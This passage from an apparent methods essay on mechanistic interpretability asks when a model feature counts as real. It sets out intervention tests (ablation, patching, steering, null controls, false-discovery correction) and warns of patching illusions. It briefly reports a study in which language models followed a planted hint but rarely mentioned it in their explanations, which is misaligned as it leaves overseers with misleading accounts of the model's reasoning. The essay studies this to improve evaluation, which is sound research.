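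Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than as a strict definition, though she adds that practitioners could treat them roughly as one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same information condition and closely related conditions on use. It drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success and failure. It also accepts tying representation to a particular task for Harding's purposes, but objects to doing so in a general account.

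In neuroscience, Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, describe four kinds of evidence. Suppose a person looks at apples and decides which to eat, and a researcher thinks that some brain activity $r$ represents ripeness $s$. The activity is sensitive to ripeness if it carries much of the information about it, which they measure as

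$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

where $H(s)$ is the total uncertainty about ripeness and $I(s;r)$ is how much of this uncertainty disappears once the activity is known. The activity is specific if ripeness explains most of its variation. (In tests on networks, specificity usually means something else, that changing a feature affects only the claimed behaviour.) It is invariant if, at a given ripeness, it doesn't vary with other things such as colour. And it is functional if the brain uses it, for instance in the decision to eat.

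Sensitivity, specificity and invariance describe statistical relations, but functionality is causal. Pohl and colleagues give the example of activity that spills over from $r$ into a neighbouring area with no role in the decision. This activity carries information about the apple and even about the person's choice, but it is not functional. By contrast, stimulating motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys biased the animals' reports of which way dots were moving, which is strong evidence that the brain uses those neurons.

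These accounts partly support the use criterion, since they treat use as important but also require other things. Pohl and colleagues say explicitly that they are not trying to settle what a representation is.

### Robustness

Some philosophers would count features as real without requiring use. William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that something is real if several independent methods can detect it, because different methods are unlikely to produce the same error. If three methods each have a 20% chance of showing a structure that isn't there, and their errors are independent, all three will show it only 0.8% of the time. Hacking himself argued this way for the reality of small bodies in blood platelets, which are visible under both electron and fluorescence microscopes, which work on different physical principles.

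Much of science relies on robustness, and testing for it does not require manipulating a model. Robustness may also be a better sign than use that a feature corresponds to something in nature. If protein models with different designs and training data all contained the same unfamiliar direction, a biologist would have good reason to investigate it, even if one of the models did not use it.

The difficulty is that the methods may not be independent. An SAE, a probe and a ranking of neurons all read the same activations on natural inputs, so if those activations contain an unused copy of some information, all three can find it and agree. In the worst case, the 0.8% in the example goes back up to 20%. Adding an intervention makes the methods much more varied, so a supporter of robustness has a reason to want one too. But on this view the intervention is one source of evidence among several,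 and a feature could be established without it.

### Patterns that make prediction cheaper

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing the data in full. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. One arrangement of five live cells, the glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps. To predict where a glider will be after 200 steps on a 100-by-100 grid, one could update all 10,000 cells at each step, for a total of 2 million updates. If nothing is in the glider's way, one could instead use its rate of movement to predict that it will have moved 50 squares diagonally.

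The rules of Conway's Game of Life mention only cells, but it would be strange to deny that there are gliders. Features could be real in the same way. If describing a feature as "zinc" lets a researcher predict what a protein model will do without following billions of multiplications, perhaps that is enough to make the feature real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect explanation with compression, but they note that a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

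Whether Dennett's standard for real patterns conflicts with the use criterion depends on what one wants to predict. In Guo and colleagues' example of two equal numbers, the unused first number is a real pattern by that standard, because on natural inputs it predicts the output perfectly and with very little computation. But it is useless for predicting what happens after an edit. A defender of real patterns who also wants to predict the results of interventions will end up with something close to the use criterion.

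### Construct validity

Psychologists have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed trusting a test of such a quality, or construct, when its scores fit into a network of predictions. Scores on an anxiety test should agree with other measures of anxiety, differ between groups that differ in anxiety, and change after treatments that reduce it. They shouldn't mostly track something else, such as reading ability.

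A zinc feature could be tested in the same way. It should be active at zinc sites in unfamiliar protein families and inactive at cysteines that bind to each other instead of to zinc. Its strength should fall when a mutation replaces one of the residues that hold the ion. Removing the feature should damage predictions around zinc ions more than predictions elsewhere. Only this last test requires an intervention inside the model.

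This approach deals with the meaning of a feature much better than a test of use alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention construct validity because researchers can agree on the data and the statistics and still disagree about what they measured. But a network of predictions has no natural stopping point, so a researcher can collect many successful correlations without ever making the one prediction that would distinguish a used feature from an unused one.

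### Asking what a finding enables

Another response is to stop asking whether features are real. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. They rate work on concreteness (how precisely it specifies an action) and validation (how well it shows that the action helps). They also ask for comparisons with ordinary methods such as prompting and further training, which often outperform interpretability methods at steering language models. Pragmatic interpretability, a related proposal from Nanda and colleagues (2025), starts from specific problems and measures progress on stand-in tasks.

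The best argument for this approach is that practical success is hard to fake. Orgad and colleagues say that acting on a finding provides evidence that it reflects the model rather than an artefact of the analysis. They cite work in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. For a scientist, learning something from a model this way may be worth more than proof that the model uses it.

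But a feature can be useful to people even if the model doesn't use it. Orgad and colleagues also cite systems that read a model's uncertainty from its activations and pass difficult questions to another model. These systems would work just as well if the first model never used that information. A model may also depend heavily on a feature that nobody has any practical reason to change. When the aim is to modify a model's output, their own criteria include testing whether changing the identified components has the predicted effect, so their framework includes the use criterion for that purpose.

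Jessica Hullman has criticised both proposals for being vague about what a concrete task is. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, she proposes that researchers specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, the information the decision-maker sees and the rule for scoring the result. They could then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with and without the information. Suppose an auditor must say whether a model was trained on toxic text, and 30% of models were. Always answering "no" is right 70% of the time. If even an ideal auditor with all the information would be right only 75% of the time, no explanation method can add more than 5 percentage points, and a disappointing result is little evidence against the method.

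In a reply that Orgad and colleagues discuss, David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody knows yet which techniques will be useful. They agree that exploratory work should continue. They propose a standard for the value of a finding, but meeting that standard does not show whether the model works as the finding claims.

### Use doesn't guarantee the right label

An intervention may show that a model uses a direction without showing what the direction represents. Baker and colleagues recount the classic case of the frog. Researchers have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and controls its strike at prey. They still disagree about whether the activity represents flies, food, or just small dark moving things.

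The parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, is a more recent example. Pohl and colleagues report that monkeys stopped responding to the number of items when drugs inactivated number-sensitive neurons there. The brain therefore uses this activity. But other studies found that activity in the region also depends on the size of the items, so it may represent a mixture of number and size.

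The zinc direction could have the same problem. Suppose it really responds to two cysteines separated by two other residues. This pattern is common in zinc fingers, so ablating the direction would damage predictions around zinc, as the zinc label predicts. But thioredoxins, a family of enzymes, have the same pattern in their active site with no zinc. The measure of sensitivity shows how easily a poor choice of examples can hide this:

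| Cysteines in the test set | Pattern, zinc | Pattern, no zinc | No pattern, zinc | No pattern, no zinc | Sensitivity to zinc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient set | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Balanced set | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A defender of the use criterion can reply that "used" already means that changing the feature has the effect the claim predicts. If the label is wrong, some of its predictions should fail. For example, removing the direction would also damage the model's predictions for thioredoxins, an effect the label "zinc" does not predict. This reply works only if researchers test cases where the competing labels make different predictions. When two labels make the same predictions for every protein anyone can find or build, no intervention can distinguish them. It is better to treat "the model uses this direction" and "this direction stands for zinc" as separate claims,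 and the second usually needs more evidence.

### Features that are idle in every test

A feature might have no effect on any input a researcher tries and still matter on others. A protein model may recognise well-studied families from their overall sequence and need its zinc direction only for unfamiliar proteins. Baker and colleagues mention a similar case in brains, where neurons hold something in working memory but never affect behaviour because the occasion to act on it doesn't arise. In a language model, such a feature might detect a rare phrase that triggers harmful behaviour, so missing it could be dangerous.

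Rare effects are easy to miss. If a feature matters on one input in 1,000, a test on 500 random inputs will contain no such input about 61% of the time. A researcher would need nearly 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Harding's conditions limit this problem by defining use relative to a task. A researcher can then say that the model doesn't use the direction to fill in residues in well-known families, without claiming anything else. But "real" then becomes "real for this task", and *Representation in large language models* says a general account should avoid that relativity. The conditions also don't help a researcher who doesn't know which inputs would make the model use the feature.

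This objection refutes "real only if used" when "used" means "used in the tests so far." It is much weaker against a rule about evidence. Under such a rule, someone who hasn't found an effect has not shown that the model uses the feature, but doesn't have to conclude that the feature is unreal.

### Variables that people choose

The causal methods behind the use criterion require well-defined variables but don't supply them. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has made this point about obesity. Asking whether obesity shortens life is ambiguous until someone says how weight would change, because dieting, exercise and surgery could affect health differently. Removing a zinc feature is ambiguous too, because a researcher can set its strength to zero, to its average, or to its value for another protein.

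The choice of feature also depends on people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that using an SAE assumes a theory, that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. They add that the best explanation depends on its purpose, since a safety guarantee needs more precision than a rough attempt at steering. A person or another language model then looks at some examples and gives the feature a label such as "zinc."

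An intervention can show that a feature is real even though the test depends on human judgement, because choosing a question doesn't determine its answer. People chose to measure temperature and decided what the units would be, but they can't choose what temperature water boils at. Once a researcher has fixed a direction, a way of changing it and a set of proteins, the effect on the model's predictions is a matter of fact that other people can check. The rival criteria also depend on judgement, because someone has to choose which methods count as independent, which data to compress and which decisions matter.

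The reply works only if researchers state their choices, including the choice of label, precisely enough for someone else to repeat them. And if they can keep redefining the variables until an intervention works, a positive result means very little. The use criterion therefore survives the objection, but only relative to a description that people have chosen, and several descriptions of the same model might meet it.

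### A weaker criterion

These premises don't support the conclusion that a feature is real only if it is used. Hacking's argument doesn't make manipulation necessary, and Woodward requires only that an intervention be possible. Alexander's dictum doesn't exclude a direction whose only effects are on probes. The conclusion also has trouble with idle features, because a feature that is unused on every protein tested so far could become real when someone tests a protein on which it is used.

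"Established only if shown to be used" states the use criterion as a rule about evidence, and so avoids most of these problems. It still needs one restriction, because researchers can establish that a feature is decodable or stable without showing use. With that restriction, the criterion becomes:

Researchers have shown that a feature is part of how a model works only when they have evidence that changing it would have effects that match the claim, for a stated set of inputs.

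A failed intervention could count against a feature's existence under the strong version, but under the weaker one it may only mean that the feature isn't established. Claiming that the model doesn't use the feature then requires separate evidence that the test would have detected an effect. Hinjos and Urcelay did not have that evidence when they clamped their zinc-finger feature and got no complete motifs.

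## How to test whether a model uses a feature

The weaker criterion requires evidence that changing a feature would have the claimed effects. A good test has six steps, from stating the claim precisely to correcting for the number of features tried. Each step guards against a different mistake. The zinc direction, with some invented numbers, illustrates how the steps fit together.

### 1. State the claim and the quantity that would answer it

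"The model uses this direction for zinc binding" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which predictions should change, on which proteins, or what the researcher will do to the direction. Joshi and colleagues recommend starting with the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. For the zinc direction, a suitable estimand is the average rise in the model's loss at zinc-binding cysteines and histidines when a researcher removes the direction at one chosen layer. The loss at a hidden residue is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct amino acid, so a higher loss means a worse prediction.

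The right quantity to estimate depends on whether the question is about association, intervention or counterfactuals, the three rungs of Pearl's ladder. In the table, $y$ is the model's output and $h$ is the part of the activation along the zinc direction.

| Rung | Question about the zinc direction | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the model's predictions vary with activity along the direction? | $p(y \mid h)$ |
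| Intervention | Do the predictions change, on average, when a researcher sets that activity to a new value? | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ |
| Counterfactual | In this one protein, would the prediction have been different with the new value? | $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$ |

Probes and feature scores give evidence of association. Ablation, patching and steering give evidence about the effects of intervening on a feature, which is enough to support a claim about average effects over a stated set of proteins.

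The third rung also requires knowing what a particular run would have produced if something in it had been different. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask whether it would have answered "Rome" if its fifth layer had held the activation from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method is to work out what else determined that run, make the change, and recompute the output with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues put necessity on this rung when the claim is about a single input.

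A trained network is deterministic, so running the same protein again without the zinc direction shows how that particular edit changes the output. But there are several ways to remove a direction, and they can give different outputs. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching a transformer answers the counterfactual question. A researcher can avoid most of this difficulty by making a claim about average effects and specifying how the direction was removed.

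A testable version of the zinc claim would be that, in protein families we did not use to find the direction, removing it raises the loss at zinc-binding residues more than elsewhere, and more than removing comparable directions does.

### 2. Find the feature on one part of the data and test it on another

A researcher who ranks 10,000 features by their effect on 500 proteins, and then reports the top feature's effect on the same 500 proteins, will usually overstate that effect. The feature ranked first partly because its measured effect on those proteins was high by chance. Testing it on new proteins removes this bias.

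*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studies whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it. The models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a hint, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Their explanations rarely mentioned the hint, but the computation behind an explanation might still use it.

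In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh erased a direction that encoded which option the hint suggested. On the questions used to choose the experiment's design, this moved the explanation by 0.0018, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint itself, and the confidence interval excluded zero. On new questions, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

Eftekharizadeh analysed the new questions only once, after fixing the methods and thresholds. This matters because splitting the data offers little protection if a researcher tries one method after another on the test data until one succeeds.

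*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) uses 60% of its 1,200 Wikipedia passages to train the SAEs, 20% to decide what each feature stands for, and 20% to test the features by intervention. The three parts are separate blocks of text, so they contain different articles. This split left 191 of the 600 selected features untestable, because they responded to something too rare in the third part. Of these, 118 had the same label, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in the second part, all in one article, and never in the third.

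Proteins would need to be split by family, with each family kept entirely inside or outside the test set. Related proteins have similar sequences, so a random split would put close relatives of many test proteins in the data used to find the feature, making the test less rigorous.

### 3. Ablate, patch and steer

Let $h$ now be the whole activation at a residue, $d$ the zinc direction (with length one), and $h^*$ the activation at a residue in another protein. Each intervention replaces $h$ with a new activation $h'$:

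$$\text{Ablation:}\quad h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$$

$$\text{Patching:}\quad h' = h + (d \cdot h^* - d \cdot h)\,d$$

$$\text{Steering:}\quad h' = h + \alpha\, d$$

In the earlier toy example, the zinc direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0). The residue that binds zinc had the activation (1.2, 1.6, −1), with strength 2 along the direction, and the other residue had (1.2, −0.9, 4), with strength 0. Ablating the direction at the first residue gives (0, 0, −1). Patching the strength from the first residue into the second gives (2.4, 0.7, 4). Steering the first residue with $\alpha = 3$ gives (3, 4, −1). Its strength is 5, which may be more than the model ever produces by itself.

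With an SAE, a researcher can ablate feature $i$ by subtracting only its own contribution, $f_i(x)\,d_i$, instead of erasing everything along its direction. This is often a better test because dictionary directions overlap, so erasing everything along one direction also removes part of what other features contributed.

We can get evidence from these edits using three measures. Let $C$ be the set of residues that bind zinc, $\neg C$ the remaining residues, and $\Delta L$ the average rise in loss after ablation.

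$$\text{Necessity} = \Delta L_C$$

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{without}}}{m_{\text{with}} - m_{\text{without}}}$$

$$\text{Specificity} = \Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}$$

Here $m$ is any measure of the behaviour, such as the probability the model assigns to cysteine at a hidden position. A sufficiency of 1 means that patching in the feature has as much effect as using a protein that has the property.

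If ablating the zinc direction raises the loss by 0.30 at zinc sites and 0.02 elsewhere, the specificity is the difference, 0.28. Since $e^{-0.30} \approx 0.74$, the probability of the correct amino acid typically falls by about 26% at zinc sites, compared with 2% elsewhere. Suppose the model also gives cysteine a probability of 0.70 at a zinc site and 0.10 at a similar position in a protein that doesn't bind zinc. If patching the direction into the second protein raises the 0.10 to 0.34, it closes 0.24 of the 0.60 gap, so the sufficiency is 0.40.

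A feature can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. If the model has two ways to predict a zinc-binding cysteine, activating either could produce the prediction, while removing one might have little effect on it. A feature can also be necessary without being sufficient, for instance if the prediction also depends on how the residues are spaced. Removing the feature where it is present and adding it where it is absent tests for both cases.

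In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out that steering at a fixed strength can have very different effects in different contexts. For SAEs, they set the chosen feature's activation to a multiple of the strongest feature activation at that position. They measure how often the intended concept appears in the output and how coherent the text remains. Across four language models and 210 open-ended prompts, interventions often made the text less coherent. Steering results are therefore hard to interpret without measuring what else the intervention damaged.

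### 4. Check that the intervention changed the internal state

An ablation may have no effect on the output because the model doesn't use the feature, or because the ablation hardly changed the activation. If the strength along the zinc direction is 0.01 at some residue, removing it moves the activation by only 0.01, so an unchanged prediction there is no evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

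Averaging over all sites can hide a feature's effect. If the feature is active at only one in ten of the zinc sites tested, and removing it raises the loss by 0.30 at those sites and not at all at the others, the average rise is 0.03, which is easy to dismiss. Reporting the result separately for the sites where the feature was active before the edit would show the 0.30 rise.

The size of the edit is $|d \cdot h|$ for ablation, $|d \cdot h^* - d \cdot h|$ for patching and $|\alpha|$ for steering. Edits along two directions of length one can differ greatly in size, because the activation may lie mostly along one and hardly at all along the other.

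The one result in Eftekharizadeh's study that met its criterion for use compared edits of unequal size. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching the hint direction had a larger effect than patching either of two control directions. But the typical edit along one control was just over a third as large as the edit along the hint direction, and along the other it was about a twelfth as large, so the hint direction may have had more effect simply because the edit was bigger. Eftekharizadeh let the pass stand because it met the rule fixed in advance, but reported the imbalance beside it. Bhalla and colleagues measure the distance between the original and edited activations for a similar reason, because a given value of $\alpha$ means different things in different methods.

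A second check is whether the test changed anything besides the feature. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so replacing the activation with the SAE's version and switching off one feature also adds the SAE's errors. Subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original activation isolates the feature's effect, as does comparing against a baseline run that uses the SAE's version with the feature left on. In Eftekharizadeh's study, an early version of a patching test deleted the hint from one of the prompts, which shifted the position of every later word, so the patched activations no longer lined up. Replacing the hint with a neutral sentence of the same length fixed the problem.

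The output measure must also detect small effects. When a language model always writes its most probable next word, an edit can change the probabilities without changing the text. In one of the models, the effect measured on the written explanation was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases, so Eftekharizadeh based the verdicts on probabilities. Similarly, a protein model's loss is a more sensitive measure than whether its first choice of amino acid has changed.

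### 5. Compare with matched null controls

Removing almost any active feature makes a model somewhat worse, so a rise of 0.30 needs a comparison. The researcher could choose 50 other features that are active about as often and as strongly as the zinc direction but respond to something else. Ablating each in turn and measuring the loss at the same zinc sites shows how much damage an irrelevant feature does. If the rises average 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then the zinc direction scores

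$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.03}{0.05} = 5.4$$

The zinc direction does much more damage than a typical control. This result is more convincing if the controls match well and the researcher tried few features.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* illustrates what such a comparison adds. It trains SAEs on two layers in each of two Pythia language models. To label a feature, it finds the word or word fragment that most often comes next when the feature is active, relative to how common it is overall. The ratio of the two frequencies is the feature's enrichment, and the labelling test accepts features with an enrichment above 4.

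Before using the labelling test, the paper tries it on four kinds of null in each of the four layers:

- A random direction.
- The direction of the most enriched feature, with its entries shuffled.
- The same direction with a lot of random noise added.
- A feature that is almost never active.

The test rejected all 16 nulls. The paper says these were easy to reject, since even the noisy copies had enrichments of 1.0 to 1.2, compared with 137 to 187 for the features they came from.

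It then takes the 150 most enriched features from each layer and ablates them one at a time on the last part of the data. The score for a feature $f$ with label $C$ is its specificity divided by the standard error:

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{SE}\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

A feature passes if $S_f > 1.96$ and the loss on $C$ rises. Each feature is compared with three matched controls, which are features from the same layer with similar activity but different labels. The controls are given the same test, using the selected feature's label. After excluding features that were too rare to test or had no suitable match, 405 remained. Of these, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls.

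The figure for the controls is slightly low because it combines the three controls for each feature by majority rule. With one control per feature it is 0.02, about what chance would produce, since a normally distributed score exceeds 1.96 about 2.5% of the time. The gap between selected features and controls is still very large, so enrichment clearly helps predict whether the model uses a feature. However, more than half of the features that passed the labelling test failed the ablation test.

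Some of those features may have failed because the test was not sensitive enough. To check this, the paper ablates directions that should matter, computed from the gradient of the model's score for the labelled word. In the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of them. In the larger model, removing these directions often damaged other predictions more than the intended one, so the check could not show whether the test was sensitive. Another experiment activates features where they are normally inactive. It supported 65% of the selected features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test, though it had no matched controls. Neither test supported 30% of the selected features.

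The analysis also changed after a first run, in which 0.46 of the selected features and 0.07 of the controls passed. The changes, all listed in the paper, included the three-way split, a new definition of the label and a different form of ablation. The share of selected features that passed stayed almost the same, but it would fall to 0.31 if features too rare to test were counted as failures.

The same paper shows how a poorly chosen test can accept null mappings between protein models. It tests whether a proposed mapping correctly matches the activations of one ESM-2 model to those of another. Linear CKA, a common measure of similarity, compares the two sets of activations without using the mapping, so rotating the mapping at random does not change the score. A test that accepted a mapping based on either this score or its reconstruction accuracy accepted 12 of 15 null mappings. The paper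 then added an intervention that changes one model's activation, uses the mapping to apply the corresponding change to the other model, and checks that both models' predictions shift in the same way. The combined test rejected every null mapping and accepted the real mapping in all three pairs of models.

Matching a control on activity or geometry may still not be enough. Eftekharizadeh wants a control that goes through the same procedure as the feature but lacks the identity of the variable in the claim. What counts as evidence is then the excess over this control:

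$$\Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

where $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of intervening on the proposed variable and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the same intervention with the control. The standard separates four claims, each of which can be true without the next. Applied to zinc, they look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | A probe reads zinc binding from the activations | Information that no later layer uses |
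| Attributed | A few components account for most of an effect | Components that matter for almost every prediction |
| Perturbable | Patching activations from another protein changes the prediction | Any foreign activation would change it |
| Causally used | Editing the zinc direction has more effect than editing a control without zinc's identity | A larger edit, or a property that always changes along with zinc |

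In Eftekharizadeh's three main models, evidence for the first three claims did not establish the fourth. Patching activations from the run that produced the answer moved the explanation by 0.194 when that run contained the original hint and by 0.189 when it contained a different hint. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from patching in activations from another run, regardless of what the hint said.

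In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction fitted to the identity of the hint accounted for about 95% of the variation in held-out data, and erasing it changed the explanation by 0.0028. This effect is small, 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint itself, but the confidence interval excluded zero. It was also larger than the effect of erasing random directions drawn to resemble the model's typical activations, so a study with only that control might have reported that the model uses the hint. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for which option each hint named and fitted another direction by the same procedure. Erasing this direction reproduced between 61% and 76% of the effect with edits of about the same size, so the result failed the rule that the control must reproduce less than half.

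Scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, so the control doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the hint's identity. It is still a much harder test than comparing against a random direction.

For zinc, the equivalent control would be to shuffle the "binds zinc" labels among cysteines and histidines, fit a new direction to the shuffled labels, and ablate it. If this raised the loss at zinc sites by 0.20, only 0.10 of the original 0.30 increase would depend on the labels being right, even with a $z$ of 5.4 against other features. Because different controls test different things, it is also useful to include untrained networks, which show whether the finding depends on training at all.

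### 6. Correct for the number of features tested

If the effects of irrelevant features follow a normal distribution, one of them will score above $z = 3$ with probability 0.00135. That sounds small, but an SAE can easily have 10,000 features. If none of them had anything to do with zinc, about 13 would still pass:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.00135 = 13.5$$

A researcher who tested all 10,000 features and published only the best few could end up with a paper made up of features that passed by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false pass by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5% overall, the threshold for each feature is a probability of 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, which corresponds to $z \approx 4.4$. The zinc direction, with a score of 5.4, passes easily. An irrelevant feature would score that high or higher with a probability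 of about 3 in 100 million, so we would expect about 0.0003 such features among 10,000.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, whose thin tails make extreme values very rare. Ablation effects may well not be normally distributed, because a few features could do far more damage than the rest. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, $z = 5.4$ implies only that at most $1/(1 + 5.4^2)$, or 3.3%, of irrelevant features could score that high, which would allow up to 332 false passes among 10,000. The true number is probably much closer to the normal estimate than to 332, but 50 controls are too few to show how a distribution behaves so far from its average.

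The calculation also assumes that the 50 controls are typical of irrelevant features, and that they give the exact mean and standard deviation. Allowing for error in the estimated mean and standard deviation raises the probability from 3 in 100 million to about 1 in a million, which still passes.

A researcher can avoid assuming a normal distribution by ranking the zinc direction among the controls. If it ranks above all $N$ of them, the p-value is $1/(N+1)$, so reaching 0.000005 would take about 200,000 controls. Testing fewer features reduces the number of controls needed. If the first part of the data narrows the 10,000 features down to 50 candidates, the threshold for each becomes 0.05/50, or 0.001, and 999 controls are enough. This works only if the final test uses different data, because the first part was already used to pick the candidates out of 10,000.

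Someone who wants a list of promising features can tolerate a few mistakes, so the relevant measure is the false discovery rate, the expected share of the list that is false. If 200 of the 10,000 features scored above 3, about 13 false passes would make up roughly 7% of the list. If only 20 did, chance could account for most of them. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, 183 of 405 irrelevant features passed, while chance would produce about 10 passes. Chance therefore doesn't explain the overall result, though a few of the individual features are probably false passes.

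### Knockoffs

Correlated features make false discoveries harder to control, because one feature can predict a label merely by resembling another that does. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this by giving every feature a knockoff, an artificial copy that competes with the original. Statisticians developed the method for problems such as finding relevant genes among thousands of candidates.

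The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another, and with the other features, as the originals do. But the procedure generates them without looking at the labels, so they contain no information about the labels beyond what the real features already provide. Enkhbayar then trains a single classifier on the originals and knockoffs together and compares the weight it gives to each:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

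where $\beta_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight of its knockoff. If feature $j$ adds nothing to the prediction, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive values are due to chance. The method selects every feature with $W_j \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

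$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\max(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \geq t\})} \leq q$$

and $q$ is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 features on a small Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method needs more examples than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active features. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, because the formula adds one to that count, and 12/129 is 0.093 while 13/129 is just over 0.1.

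The guarantee concerns the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these particular 129 features could be false. It also depends on how accurately the knockoffs imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but the strength of an SAE feature is often exactly zero and never negative. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal is too strong, because the method can fail to select a relevant feature.

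Knockoffs test whether a feature is associated with the labels, which here are people's judgments of whether each review was positive. The calculation doesn't include the language model's output, so the method could select a feature that no later layer uses. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method does not establish causal importance.

Knockoffs are therefore most useful for choosing what to test. They could reduce thousands of features in a protein model to a few dozen that each add something to the prediction of zinc binding. The researcher would then ablate each of these in protein families not used in the selection and compare it with its own matched controls.

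## How an intervention test can mislead

An intervention test can give a false pass, where a feature passes although the model doesn't use it, or a false failure, where a feature fails although the model does use it. False passes are the more serious problem for the use criterion, because under that criterion a successful intervention is the deciding evidence that a feature is real.

### A patch that opens its own route

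An intervention test can give a false pass even when the activation has only two numbers. Suppose the first number is +1 when a residue binds zinc and −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second number determines the output, but it is 0 on every natural input. The model therefore gives the same output whether or not the residue binds zinc.

Now suppose a researcher tests the diagonal direction, halfway between the two numbers. A zinc-binding residue has the activation (1, 0), so its strength along the diagonal is $1/\sqrt{2}$. A residue that doesn't bind zinc has the activation (−1, 0) and strength $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Patching the first strength into the second residue gives

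$$(-1,\ 0) + \sqrt{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}},\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = (0,\ 1)$$

The second number has gone from 0 to 1, which changes the output as if the researcher had switched zinc binding on. Patching either number alone would not change the output, because the first has no effect on it and the second is 0 in both residues.

Patching a direction means replacing a model's activation along that direction with its value from another input. This can change the output even when the model doesn't normally use the direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion. For a patch to change the output, the activation along the direction must differ between the two inputs, and later layers must respond to it. A diagonal direction that combines two numbers in the activation can meet both conditions. The first number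 differs between the inputs but is causally disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but doesn't vary on natural inputs.

Checking that the edit changed the activation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the edit did change it. Comparing the diagonal with random directions wouldn't either, because no direction in this example has a larger effect than the diagonal. Ablation is just as misleading, because removing the diagonal from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which also changes the output.

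The problem is most likely when researchers choose a direction for its effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by training a direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way. In the two-number model, DAS would converge to the diagonal. Training an SAE on the same activations would not favor the diagonal, since the second number never varies. But a researcher who tests thousands of SAE features and keeps the ones with the largest steering effects is also choosing by effect.

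### The illusion in GPT-2

Each layer of a transformer has an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP expands the activation to 3,072 numbers, and a matrix then reduces these to 768. At least 2,304 independent directions in the larger space are therefore disconnected, meaning that changing the activation along them has no effect on anything later in the model.

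Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how the model does this. Heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use the signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

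Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order in this MLP, and another in the residual stream, the activation to which every layer adds its output. They measured the percentage by which patching reduced the difference between the model's score for the correct name and its score for the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
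|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

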